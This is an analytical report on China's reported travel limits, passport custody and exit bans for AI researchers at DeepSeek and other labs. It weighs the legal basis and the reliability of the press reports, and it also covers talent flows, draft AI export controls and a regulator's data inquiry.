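Putting such a ban in a regulation also raises a legal objection. Under China's Legislation Law, only laws made by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can restrict personal liberty, and Song reports a scholar's argument that exit bans are such restrictions. The government answers that the main law authorises it to add grounds for exit bans, and Article 12(6) does so fairly clearly.

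### An engineer who wants to attend a conference

Suppose a DeepSeek engineer wants to present a published paper at a conference in Paris in early 2027. She has broken no rules, holds no post involving state secrets, and is not involved in a court case or criminal investigation.

She first needs her passport. If High-Flyer has it, she can ask for it back, and the company has no clear legal right to refuse. She could complain to the labour authorities, but few people would want a dispute with their employer over a conference. If she falsely told the police that she had lost the passport in order to get a new one, officials could refuse her travel documents or permission to leave under Article 3 of Order No. 841, which covers people who make false statements.

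She may also need her manager's permission to miss work. If she goes without it, the company might discipline her, but border officers have no reason to stop her. Song and Guan likewise distinguish an exit ban from an employer's internal approval and custody of passports. An employer's permission also does not protect a traveller from a ban.

Her talk should not cause trouble if she keeps to the published paper. If somebody asks how DeepSeek prepared its training data, she should know whether the method is on a control list before she answers. The Han Kun lawyers advise companies to check this before staff travel and to keep a record of the review, and they list AI researchers among those who need particular care. But the fact that she might reveal something in Paris is not a breach, so Article 4(3) gives the commerce ministry no ground to stop her from going.

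A ministry could still ban her from leaving under Article 12(5), without accusing her of anything, if it decided that her trip might endanger national security. Normally she should receive a written notice, but if officials used the security exception, she might find out only at passport control. The ban would also apply to a conference in Hong Kong, since Article 89 of the main law counts a trip there from the mainland as leaving the country.

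In theory, she could challenge the ban through an administrative review or in court, but some people have not been able to find out which authority banned them. In a Shanghai case that Song describes, the police refused a man a passport because he was on an internal list of criminal suspects. The court upheld the refusal without examining whether he belonged on the list.

If no authority has banned her from leaving, she can show her passport and go. If an official had told her that she needed government approval and she left without it, she would break none of the provisions discussed here unless she held a secret post. But she would give officials a reason to consider a ban.

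### Which reported practices have a legal basis?

The table compares the practices reported since 2025 with these provisions.

| Reported practice | Possible legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States and its allies | Officials need no special power to give advice | Order No. 841 now provides for travel warnings, but it came later and lists dangers such as war, crime and disease |
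| Reporting trips in advance and describing them afterwards | Possibly secrecy rules, for people in secret posts | No basis in these provisions for other private employees |
| Passport custody at High-Flyer | The employees' consent | The Passport Law gives employers no power to seize passports, and labour law restricts withholding documents |
| Government approval for selected AI staff | Article 45 of the State Secrets Law, for people in secret posts | Importance to the country is not the same as holding a secret post |
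| Government approval for their spouses and children | None, unless the relative also holds a secret post | Family ties are not a ground in any of these provisions |
| Exit bans on two Manus co-founders | Article 12(5), or Article 12(2) if they were criminal suspects | The authorities have not published a decision, and the reported bans came before Order No. 841 |

The exit bans therefore have the firmest legal basis, although they are the harshest measure. The approval rules, which seem to affect more people, depend at least partly on informal pressure. Unpublished instructions could fill some of the gaps, but researchers cannot check them.

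Informal pressure can still be effective because researchers know that Article 12(5) is broad enough for a ministry to turn an official's request into a ban without proving a breach. Informal pressure also has an advantage for officials, because a researcher who stays at home at their request has no decision to appeal against, whereas a formal ban has to come from an identifiable authority and normally requires written reasons.

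## How reliable are the accounts?

Many outlets have written about travel limits on Chinese AI staff, but almost all of them repeated reporting from one of four newsrooms. The Information reported on DeepSeek's staff and investors, The Wall Street Journal on the advice to avoid the United States, the Financial Times on the exit bans at Manus, and Bloomberg on the 2026 approval rule. All four relied on unnamed sources, and no company notice or official instruction about travel by AI staff has become public.

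### Who reported what

| Claim | Original report | Sources | Support from another newsroom | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek limited some researchers' travel | The Information, March 2025 | Three people "familiar with the company" | None | None known |
| High-Flyer held passports | The same article | Probably the same three people | None | None known |
| Zhejiang officials screened investors | The same article | Two other people "with knowledge of the situation" | None | None known |
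| Officials advised against trips to the United States | The Wall Street Journal, February 2025 | "People familiar with the matter" | Partial, from Bloomberg in 2026 | No immediate reply from China's State Council Information Office or the White House |
| Some private AI staff need official approval to travel | Bloomberg, May and September 2026 | "People familiar with the matter" | None | No reply from the industry ministry, DeepSeek or Alibaba |

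By The Information's description, its three sources on travel were closer to DeepSeek than its two sources on the screening of investors. A DeepSeek researcher would know firsthand whether she could still travel freely. The sources on screening may have been investors whom officials had vetted, or may have been repeating what someone told them when a meeting fell through.

The passport claim has less support than its wide coverage might suggest. It became widely known through Kylie Robison's short post for The Verge, *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*, which credits The Information's article and its three anonymous sources. The opening of that article covers the travel limits and the investor screening but not the passports. The passports are therefore probably a further detail from the people who described the travel limits, and if those people were wrong about one,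 they could easily have been wrong about both.

Only the Journal's report of advice about American trips has any support from a second newsroom. The Journal also reported that AI executives who did travel had to tell the authorities beforehand. Fifteen months later, Bloomberg's own sources said that some AI engineers in private companies had "for some time" been required to report foreign trips, according to the text on ThePrint. That supports the requirement to report trips but not the advice, for which Bloomberg cited the Journal.

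Reuters covered both stories without confirming either. It attributed the travel advice to the Journal, and The Standard and The Korea Times then printed the Reuters version, so all four accounts rest on the Journal's reporting. When Bloomberg's story came out, Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, wrote that Reuters "couldn't immediately verify the report".

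### Silence from DeepSeek and the ministries

DeepSeek and High-Flyer do not appear to have confirmed or denied the passport report. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Tackles Evolving Info Security Concerns*, DeepSeek issued its first official statement on an earlier controversy in February 2025, a month before the passport report, when several governments were blocking its chatbot. The statement warned that false information and fake accounts were causing confusion. The Chinese government also responded, saying it did not demand data from companies.

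DeepSeek's silence is only slight evidence that the report of confiscated passports was true. The company had a reason to deny a false report, since it could put off recruits, but it also had a reason to say nothing. Officials in its own province were telling AI executives to stay away from the United States, and DeepSeek might have looked careless if it had announced that its researchers could travel wherever they liked.

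The ministries' silence is even less informative. Bloomberg faxed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but its sources had not identified the agencies behind the approval rule, so it may have asked the wrong ministry.

False stories about DeepSeek were common at the time. Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) counted 12 listed companies in mainland China that had denied working with DeepSeek after rumours of partnerships pushed up share prices. DeepSeek's own chatbot repeated some of the false claims. But these were rumours about the stock market, and a report by two named journalists citing three people close to a company is better evidence than an anonymous post. The listed companies also had shareholders to inform, whereas DeepSeek and High-Flyer were private and could ignore a story they disliked.

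### From "company executives" to "the Chinese government"

Osawa and Liu wrote that "company executives" had barred some researchers from travelling freely. Within about a week, other outlets were attributing the restrictions to the state. The Asia Business Daily's article on the passports opens with "The Chinese government has confiscated the passports of employees at AI startup DeepSeek". Two paragraphs later, it says High-Flyer confiscated them.

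The phrase "national treasure" changed in a similar way. Osawa and Liu wrote that DeepSeek's success had earned it "a status akin to national treasure in China", which was their own comparison, not an official's. NDTV then reported that Xi Jinping's administration "has even labelled DeepSeek a 'national treasure'", and Firstpost made the same claim on 17 March, three days after the original article. The Asia Business Daily more carefully attributed the label to "some reports". None of them cites a speech or a document. Jain's headline, *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers*, contains both mistakes, although the article begins by saying that the company withheld the passports.

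These versions are so similar that the outlets probably copied from an intermediary. The Asia Business Daily names the American technology site TechCrunch as its source. But it dates TechCrunch's story to 22 March, five days after Firstpost's article, so either that date is wrong or Firstpost got the claim elsewhere.

The Information's paywall probably made the errors more likely. Firstpost quotes two of Robison's sentences about engineers handing in their passports but credits them to The Information. NDTV made a more serious mistake. Robison wrote that The Information cited three anonymous sources, but NDTV reported that Robison "cited three unnamed sources". NDTV's readers would naturally conclude that The Verge had found three sources of its own and that two newsrooms had confirmed the story.

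Firstpost also described the travel advice as "an order prohibiting AI experts and researchers from visiting the United States", although Nover had already pointed out that there was no official ban. Some outlets, such as The Decoder, repeated the DeepSeek story accurately and left open who had imposed the limits.

Bloomberg's report of May 2026 grew in much the same way:

- Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* applied the rule to "people working in AI at private firms", although Bloomberg had described selected individuals.
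- The Next Web wrote of controls growing to cover "several thousand researchers". Bloomberg had said it was unclear how many people the rule would affect.
- King of Computer Media's *China Expands AI Talent Exit Controls* (2026), on a Taiwanese technology site, claimed that executives at Alibaba as well as DeepSeek had reportedly been asked to surrender their passports. It also credited the 2025 passport report to "Singaporean media".
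- Mentat's *Passports to the firm* added Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to the companies under travel controls. The Next Web had named those three in a different context, the instruction to refuse American capital, which is probably where the mistake came from.

Almost all the changes in the retellings made the controls seem harsher, broader or more official, which is a reason to distrust any detail that appears only in a retelling. One such detail is the claim that Zhejiang officials warned headhunters to stay away, which can be traced back only as far as Noqta.

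### Did High-Flyer start holding passports in December 2025?

Several websites date the holding of passports to December 2025. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* states that Bloomberg "traces the soft version to December 2025", when High-Flyer informally held some DeepSeek executives' passports. The same page later credits the claim to Great Andhra, an Indian website that was summarising earlier coverage. Mentat gives the same date but refers to staff rather than executives.

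Bloomberg is very unlikely to be the source of the December 2025 passport claim. Its wire text of 26 May 2026 mentions neither that month nor any passports at DeepSeek, and the version on Bloomberg Law opens the same way. Bloomberg could have added the detail to a later version, but Newtalk's and InternetUA's summaries of its September story don't include the claim either. The Information is also an unlikely source. Its list of DeepSeek articles has only one from December 2025, about smuggled Nvidia chips.

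The December claim looks like the March 2025 report with a new date. In both, the same fund holds the passports because the work might involve state secrets. The executives may also come from the March report, but there they imposed the restriction, while in the December version they lost their passports. A writer working from a summary could easily have confused the two roles.

Bloomberg's later story dates the government's approval rule to the beginning of 2026. If High-Flyer had begun collecting passports in December 2025, the two measures would look like parts of one policy, but the original date puts the company's action almost a year before the government's.

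### Does Bloomberg contradict The Information?

The strongest reason to doubt The Information's 2025 report comes from Bloomberg, whose sources said that official approval for trips at private firms was new in 2026. Before then, they said, some engineers were sure only that they had to report their trips. If The Information was right, some DeepSeek researchers had already been required for more than a year to get someone's permission.

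The two accounts are compatible if DeepSeek imposed its own rule. In the summer of 2025, a researcher might have had to ask High-Flyer for her passport and also tell the authorities where she was going. Because the passport rule would have been her employer's, a source whom Bloomberg asked about government rules would have mentioned only the duty to tell the authorities. In 2026, officials would have gained the power to refuse the trip, which until then only her employer had.

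An official order in 2025 is consistent with Bloomberg's account only if the order was an informal instruction that Bloomberg's sources had not heard about or did not regard as government approval. The need for this assumption makes it somewhat more likely that the company acted on its own initiative. If the government had confiscated the passports in March 2025, as The Asia Business Daily wrote, Bloomberg could hardly have described government restrictions at DeepSeek as new in 2026.

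Bloomberg could also be wrong about when the restrictions began. People tend to date a rule from the day they first hear of it, and officials were telling specialists about this one individually. Bloomberg's second story gave an earlier date than its first had implied.

A more awkward problem is that Bloomberg's May story doesn't mention that DeepSeek, one of the two private companies it names, had reportedly been holding passports since 2025. The obvious place to mention this was where the story notes that state-owned enterprises hold senior executives' passports and then says that it is unusual for the government to restrict travel at private firms. Bloomberg cited the Journal's 2025 report and the Financial Times' report on Manus, but not The Information's.

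Bloomberg's reporters may have left out the passport claim because they could not confirm it, because their sources worked elsewhere, or because they lacked space. High-Flyer may also have returned the passports by then. The omission makes the 2025 report's passport claim a little less credible, though it does not show that the report was false. It casts more doubt on whether the company was still holding passports in 2026.

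### The case for belief

Osawa and Liu knew the subject well. In the three and a half weeks before the passport article, one or both of them had written three other exclusives on DeepSeek or its effects, according to The Information's list for early 2025. One of these, on 19 February, reported that DeepSeek was considering outside money for the first time, so the reporters were probably in touch with people who knew about possible investments. The 19 February article also makes the screening claim more believable, because investors had a reason to ask for meetings even though Liang was in no hurry to accept their money.

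Some of The Information's later reports on DeepSeek can be checked. In April 2026 Liu, Osawa and a colleague reported that the company had begun to raise outside money. The company did raise it, and registration records later named the investors. The Information was less reliable on timing. On 9 January 2026 it reported that DeepSeek was expected to release its V4 model in the coming weeks, but the preview did not appear until April. This record suggests that its reporters have real contacts around DeepSeek, but it cannot show that any particular source was right about the passports.

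The Information still listed the passport article under its original headline in April 2026, more than a year after publication. If DeepSeek had shown that the central claim was false, The Information would probably have published a correction or a follow-up.

The reported controls were familiar in China, where universities and state companies had held staff passports for years, and High-Flyer could easily have done the same. That makes the claim more plausible, but it would also have made a false rumour easier to believe. Someone who heard that a DeepSeek engineer had cancelled a trip, for example, might have assumed that the company had taken her passport.

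The later approval rule and Order No. 841 make it much harder to doubt that anyone would treat engineers at a hedge fund's AI laboratory like nuclear scientists, as a sceptic reasonably could have in early 2025. But neither shows what DeepSeek's managers did a year earlier.

Separate newsrooms reported related controls, which makes the accounts more credible because the same few people are unlikely to have misled all of them. But each newsroom described a different measure, so the reports are stronger evidence that Chinese officials wanted to keep important AI specialists in China than they are for any single claim about how officials did it.

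### The case for doubt

A year and a half after the passport report, no DeepSeek employee appeared to have said publicly that the company kept their passport, and no photograph of a notice to staff had appeared. That is not very surprising for a laboratory of about 130 people, where managers could give the instruction in person. The lack of such evidence is more surprising for the 2026 approval rule, which reportedly covers people at several companies and some of their relatives, because more people could talk openly or leak a message. However, Bloomberg's sources said that officials informed people individually, which would leave fewer documents to leak.

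The anonymous sources may also have had reasons to make the rule sound stricter than it was. A competitor that wanted to hire DeepSeek's researchers would have liked candidates to hear that the company kept passports. An employee who resented the rule might have hoped that publicity would embarrass the managers into dropping it. An official might have wanted other companies to follow DeepSeek's example. A resentful employee could still be an excellent witness, and there is no evidence that any of these people spoke to The Information.

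The reported investor screening may have been a polite excuse, which would not explain the travel limits. Liang disliked meeting investors, and DeepSeek's staff could have turned them away by saying that the province had to approve them first. If so, the two people who reported the screening could have honestly described a government rule that did not exist or was much looser than they thought.

The newsrooms had incentives too. The Information sells subscriptions, and exclusive stories about a company that had just shaken the stock market were valuable. Three of the four newsrooms are American, and many of their readers already suspected that the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek. Editors are less likely to question a claim closely when it fits what readers expect. But The Information attributed the travel limits to executives, even though blaming the government would have made a more dramatic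 story, and that counts in its favour.

### How likely is each claim?

**Officials very likely did advise people against travelling to the United States.** The Journal described two specific cases, one involving a named person, and Bloomberg's sources later supported the claim that people had to report trips. We are less certain how strongly officials pressed people not to go, because retellings range from "recommend" to "instructing".

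**The reported 2026 approval rule for a limited group of people is likely true.** The evidence comes from one newsroom, Bloomberg, but it published two detailed stories four months apart and was careful in both about what it did not know. The exit bans and the new regulation make the rule easier to believe. It is less certain that the rule extends to spouses and children, since only two sources described officials giving specialists that instruction.

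**The reported travel limits on some DeepSeek researchers are likely real.** Three people close to the company described them to reporters who knew the company well, and Bloomberg's account is consistent with executives having made the rule.

High-Flyer probably held researchers' passports in early 2025. This is less certain than the claim that it limited their travel, because holding passports would limit travel, but the company could also have limited travel in other ways. There is little evidence about whether the company still held the passports in 2026.

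**Investor screening in Zhejiang is slightly more likely than not to have happened.** This claim has fewer sources than the other main claims, and Liang's reluctance to see investors could explain much of what those sources observed. A loose arrangement in which officials asked to hear about visitors is easier to believe than a rule that covered every potential investor.

The claim that the government ordered DeepSeek to hold the passports is unproven, and it is somewhat more likely that the company decided to do so itself. The stronger claim, that the government itself confiscated the passports, is almost certainly an error introduced as the story was repeated. The "national treasure" label attributed to Xi's administration and the December 2025 date are almost certainly errors of the same kind.

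## What does protection as a strategic asset do to a lab and its research?

DeepSeek gives away its models while its owner holds on to the researchers' passports. The two policies are compatible because a published model contains only part of what its makers know. An engineer who helped build R1 may need permission to travel to California, even though anyone there can download the model.

### What a published model leaves out

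Someone who downloads open weights can run the model, adapt it with their own data and test what it does well. DeepSeek's papers also describe its designs. *Native Sparse Attention*, for instance, gives enough detail for a competent team elsewhere to build its own version of the method.

The weights don't reveal which texts DeepSeek used for training or how it prepared them. Papers mostly describe what worked, so a competitor may waste months and a lot of computing power on ideas that DeepSeek has already tried and dropped.

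Nor can anyone learn from the weights whether DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia chips or when it plans to release its next model.

Engineering skill is missing too, because much of it is tacit. Someone who has watched several large training runs go wrong may recognise the early signs of the next failure without being able to write them down as rules. Open weights arguably make such people more valuable, since a competitor can download R1 for free but still needs people with this skill to build its successor.

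Visa rules, security reviews and travel scrutiny have made it harder for these people to move between China and the United States. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," said Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026).

A secret release date has no value once the model is out, and an unpublished method loses its value when competitors find it or something better. A researcher's skill stays useful for longer because it also helps with later models. A restriction meant to protect secrets could therefore end some time after a researcher stops working on them, but one meant to keep skilled people in China has no natural end. Nobody reported an end date for the rule at DeepSeek, which fits the aim of keeping skilled people in China at least as well as the aim of protecting secrets.

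### What travel limits can prevent

Travel limits will stop few deliberate leaks, since a researcher can send a file from home, but they are better at keeping expertise in China. A foreign lab that wants to learn how DeepSeek trains its models would probably need one of DeepSeek's engineers for months or years. It could hire her to work remotely from Hangzhou, but she might then break Chinese export rules while still in China, where the police could arrest her.

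If DeepSeek alone had imposed the limit, she could presumably resign, collect her passport and fly to California. Under the official approval rule of 2026, resigning might not remove the limit.

If she joined ByteDance instead, Liang Wenfeng would lose a researcher, but the government would lose little because her knowledge would stay in China. The company and the state both have an interest in keeping researchers away from American labs, but only the company has much reason to keep them at DeepSeek.

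### How many researchers move each way

The best recent figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They counted people as "Chinese-origin" if they took their undergraduate degree in China, whatever their nationality.

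| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors of Chinese origin, wherever they work | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the United States for each US-origin author in China | 46 | 30 |

News reports often misread the last of these figures. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one "made the reverse move". That one is someone with an American first degree who works in China, though readers might take it to mean a Chinese researcher who went home. A researcher who studied at Peking University, took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined DeepSeek would not appear on either side of the ratio. It shows that few Americans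 go to work in China, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return.

Ma and Yang also found that China had a net loss of 1,729 researchers, while the United States gained 2,145. The Chinese figure seems to count only researchers in the sample. If 57% of some 10,000 authors were of Chinese origin and 31% of those worked abroad, about 1,800 had left. The few foreigners who came to China would explain why the net loss was slightly smaller.

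Having so few foreign researchers is a weakness for a country that wants to attract scientists. Chinese-origin researchers working in China made up about 39% of the whole sample, so only about 2% were researchers from elsewhere working there. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants over the previous two years. Reports that Chinese colleagues need permission to travel are unlikely to help China recruit foreign researchers.

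China was nevertheless keeping many more of its own researchers in 2025 than in 2022. Ma and Yang think this was probably because Chinese graduates could find work more easily in a booming industry at home and because American visa rules had become stricter. Neither explanation involves Chinese travel controls. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma called the Chinese industry "formidable" and named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples.

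The controls came too late to explain much of the change. Many researchers in the sample had chosen where to study or work years before the 2025 conference, and Bloomberg dated the approval rule to 2026. Experts cited by IANS say the effects of recent American visa restrictions and funding cuts may not show up in the figures yet either. Judging by the figures, officials tightened their hold on researchers as more of them were staying by choice.

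### Do Chinese researchers abroad return?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had earlier asked whether Chinese AI researchers in the United States were going home in large numbers, and updated a 2020 dataset that included a sample of 675 leading researchers. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the original study, tracked 100 Chinese researchers who were at American organisations when NeurIPS accepted their papers in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA, an Asian technology news site.

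The career moves of DeepSeek's authors seem to show the opposite. The Hoover Institution (2026), working with Stanford HAI, extended the earlier count of 223 authors to 356 by adding the company's papers on V3.2 and V4. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States, most went back.

The two results differ mainly because of whom the researchers counted. Sheehan started with people at American organisations and looked at where they went, while the Hoover study started with contributors to a Chinese lab's papers, most of whom were probably in China anyway. Sheehan's figure, about one in ten for the 2019 group, is the better guide to how often established researchers in America return to China.

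The Hoover figures are more useful for judging how much DeepSeek depends on returning researchers. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations Hoover could trace, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 with an American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations each, the highest of any group. DeepSeek could probably manage with fewer returning researchers, but it would lose some of its most accomplished contributors.

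### Careers under a travel limit

Choosing whom to restrict by their importance gives young researchers a reason to leave early. A doctoral student in Beijing can probably go abroad without asking anyone. If she stays, joins DeepSeek and makes an important discovery, officials might put her on their list, and she would no longer be free to leave. A student who wants the option of working in London or Singapore might therefore go before her first major paper.

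There is no evidence yet of such early departures. Li expected a different pattern, in which elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the contacts and money to move, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. That forecast is reasonable for visas and other obstacles that affect everyone, but the Chinese approval rule applies first to the people who would otherwise move most easily.

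Researchers already abroad face a similar choice in reverse. If they return for a job in Hangzhou, they could be unable to go back to America later, even to visit former colleagues. Those with a spouse's career or a child's schooling to consider may decline an offer for that reason alone, particularly now that officials reportedly control some family trips too.

The effect on recruitment also depends on which other labs have the same rule. In March 2025, when DeepSeek was the only private lab known to hold its employees' passports, a candidate who minded could choose Alibaba. An official rule that covers several companies removes DeepSeek's disadvantage against the others, but makes all of them less attractive relative to foreign labs. A Chinese lab can compensate with higher pay or more interesting work, and DeepSeek can offer a place in one of the country's best-known research programmes.

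DeepSeek did not lose its team in the year after the passport report. Its R1 paper marks contributors who had left the company with an asterisk. It marked six in January 2025, ten in the version that *Nature* published in September and five in January 2026. The drop to five may mean that some people came back, or only that DeepSeek revised the list. The Hoover study also identified a "Key Team" of 31 people named on all seven main papers. This group was no smaller than when there were only five papers, so few members, if any, can have dropped out.

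These figures do not show that the travel limits worked. Most people who leave a lab stay in the same country, and the researchers who left DeepSeek went to Chinese companies such as Xiaomi. The Hoover count was also finished in June 2026, before the reports of further departures that September.

Conference attendance is the most obvious everyday loss, but there are no figures on it for DeepSeek. A missed trip doesn't stop a paper from having influence. The median number of citations per DeepSeek author rose from 249 to 681 in a year, although most of those citations would have come whether or not anyone travelled. A researcher is more likely to miss informal information. At a poster session, for example, she might hear that three other groups have tried her next idea and given up.

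### What the lab gets in return

Officials can help protect a lab from some threats it could not easily handle alone, including foreign recruiters, arrests of staff abroad and thieves who pose as investors.

Money is a more visible benefit. State-linked investors supplied a substantial part of what DeepSeek raised in 2026. A fund manager at a state-owned company has less to fear from losing money on a firm that the country's leaders value. Official protection doesn't explain all of the funding, though, because private companies such as Tencent also invested.

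The protection was weakest against the threat that worried Liang most, the loss of researchers to other Chinese companies.

### Controls on the models themselves

In 2026 officials turned their attention from AI staff to the technology they produce. In July they were reportedly discussing limits on overseas access to Chinese models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to national security and the contest with Washington.

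The AI entries were part of a draft list of 40 technologies that also covered solar power and biomedicine. The ministries proposed to ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They proposed to ban the export of AI methods for generating malicious code and to restrict the export of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities.

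The draft covers large models partly because of their training data. Companies could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law, and would need a licence for one trained on "important data", the class below it, regardless of the number of parameters. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, also lists numerical tests, including training that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a size above 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the top ten in the world. It does not specify whether a model must meet one or all of them. If one is enough, the capability test matters most for DeepSeek, which is known for getting good results from comparatively little computing power.

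Xinhua, the state news agency, published the commerce ministry's explanation of how the rules would apply to companies that take a restricted model abroad. Officials grant an automatic licence almost as soon as a company reports the export.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Outside the rules |
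| Publishes the technology openly for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Passes on technology that is already public | Outside the rules |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model locally for a customer abroad | Licence required |

The draft would therefore make it easier for DeepSeek to publish a model for anyone to use than to sell a private copy to a bank in Dubai. That suits DeepSeek, which already publishes its weights, and may encourage other companies to do the same. The automatic licence for publishing weights also fits the view that the most valuable knowledge is not in them, since officials would be unlikely to have offered it if they thought open weights gave away China's advantage.

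Even with an automatic licence, however, a company has to notify officials before it publishes, and they could ask it to wait. The ministries could also remove the exception for open releases later without designing a new system.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, while the ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. According to Yuyuan Tantian, registration is meant to let regulators know early what companies want to export. In that respect it resembles travel reporting, while a licence resembles travel approval.

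On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open releases and overseas licensing. Some English headlines said the companies had won approval, which goes further than the Chinese text. Their models were already in use around the world, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, so registration did not give them their first access to foreign markets.

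The announcement came from an account whose operators had an interest in calming the industry. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about it. The announcement is still believable, because either company could have contradicted a false claim about itself and officials had good reason to process the first cases quickly.

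The draft could also affect researchers personally, because a breach of technology-export rules can lead to an exit ban under Order No. 841. Once the ministries add a technology to the catalogue, an engineer could export it illegally, perhaps by helping a foreign partner with an unpublished method.

### The internet regulator's inquiry

DeepSeek has faced investigation despite its importance. In September 2026 The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over their handling of users' data. One of the article's two reporters, Qianer Liu, had also co-written the passport story.

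The inquiry followed a 10 September report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of relaying their customers' requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts and collecting the answers. A lab can use such answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges in all, and attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges all took place within 14 days in July.

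The regulator summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026). Jing Yang, the other reporter on the story, attributed this to the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials apparently cared more about the content of the exchanges than their number, since Alibaba's total was more than twelve times DeepSeek's. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency relaying Western reports, described a fear that the companies had exposed sensitive data from the Chinese military, police and businesses.

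By 22 September officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek sent an American company almost 900,000 requests a day without any researcher leaving Hangzhou. Holding researchers' passports does not prevent that kind of leak. The requests mostly contained other people's information rather than DeepSeek's own methods, but officials presumably care about both.

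The inquiry also shows why protection tends to bring supervision. Officials who believe that a company's knowledge and data matter to national security have reason to worry about the company's own mistakes as well as about foreigners. The internet regulator can order a product off the market without going to court, so DeepSeek, despite its fame, had to take the regulator's questions seriously.

### How much independence is left?

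DeepSeek has kept most of its independence as a business. Liang controls it, chose his investors and got most of them to accept a passive role. The company still publishes its models, and officials are not known to have stopped or delayed a release to keep a model in China. Yuyuan Tantian quotes two lawyers who took part in discussions of the export draft and thought the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The source is sympathetic, but the lawyers' account suggests that leading labs can influence the rules they have to follow.

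In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that failed attempts to train a model on Huawei's chips had delayed its release. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training, but officials may have more influence over how it builds its models than that suggests. Even without an order, the company has good reasons to try what they recommend, because it needs their goodwill for its researchers' trips, its planned share sale and the outcome of an inquiry.

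DeepSeek has lost the most independence in activities that cross China's border. By the autumn of 2026 some of its people reportedly needed consent to travel, it had to register certain technology before exporting it, and the internet regulator was asking where its users' data had gone. Inside China, Liang still seems free to decide what the lab works on and whom it hires. He would find it much harder to move the company to Singapore, sell it to an American buyer or send a team to work abroad for a year. He has shown no sign of wanting to do any of these things, so the limits have probably hindered him less than they would a founder who planned to leave.

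## What does it change between China and other countries?

On 13 March 2025, the day before The Information published its passport story, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, signed the submission on the government's planned AI strategy. The passage gives no evidence of a subsidy or of officials directing DeepSeek's work. OpenAI argues more convincingly that the Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data on demand.

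OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and in the same document it asked Washington to shield American labs from state AI laws. OpenAI proposed a narrower ban than some headlines suggested. It wanted countries with the best access to American technology to ban Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks", to help secure their data centres.

### What the United States restricted

American agencies first acted against DeepSeek because they were worried about data. *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025) reported that bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek on government devices. Virginia, Texas and New York had similar bans, and 21 state attorneys general wanted Congress to pass a law. On 3 March, two members of the House intelligence committee wrote to warn state governors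 that DeepSeek's users were unknowingly sharing sensitive information with the Communist Party. Their letter came before the passport report and was about what users typed into the chatbot, not how closely officials guarded the people who made it.

In June 2025, an unnamed State Department official made a more serious accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. "Willingly" describes a company that cooperates with the state rather than one the state runs.

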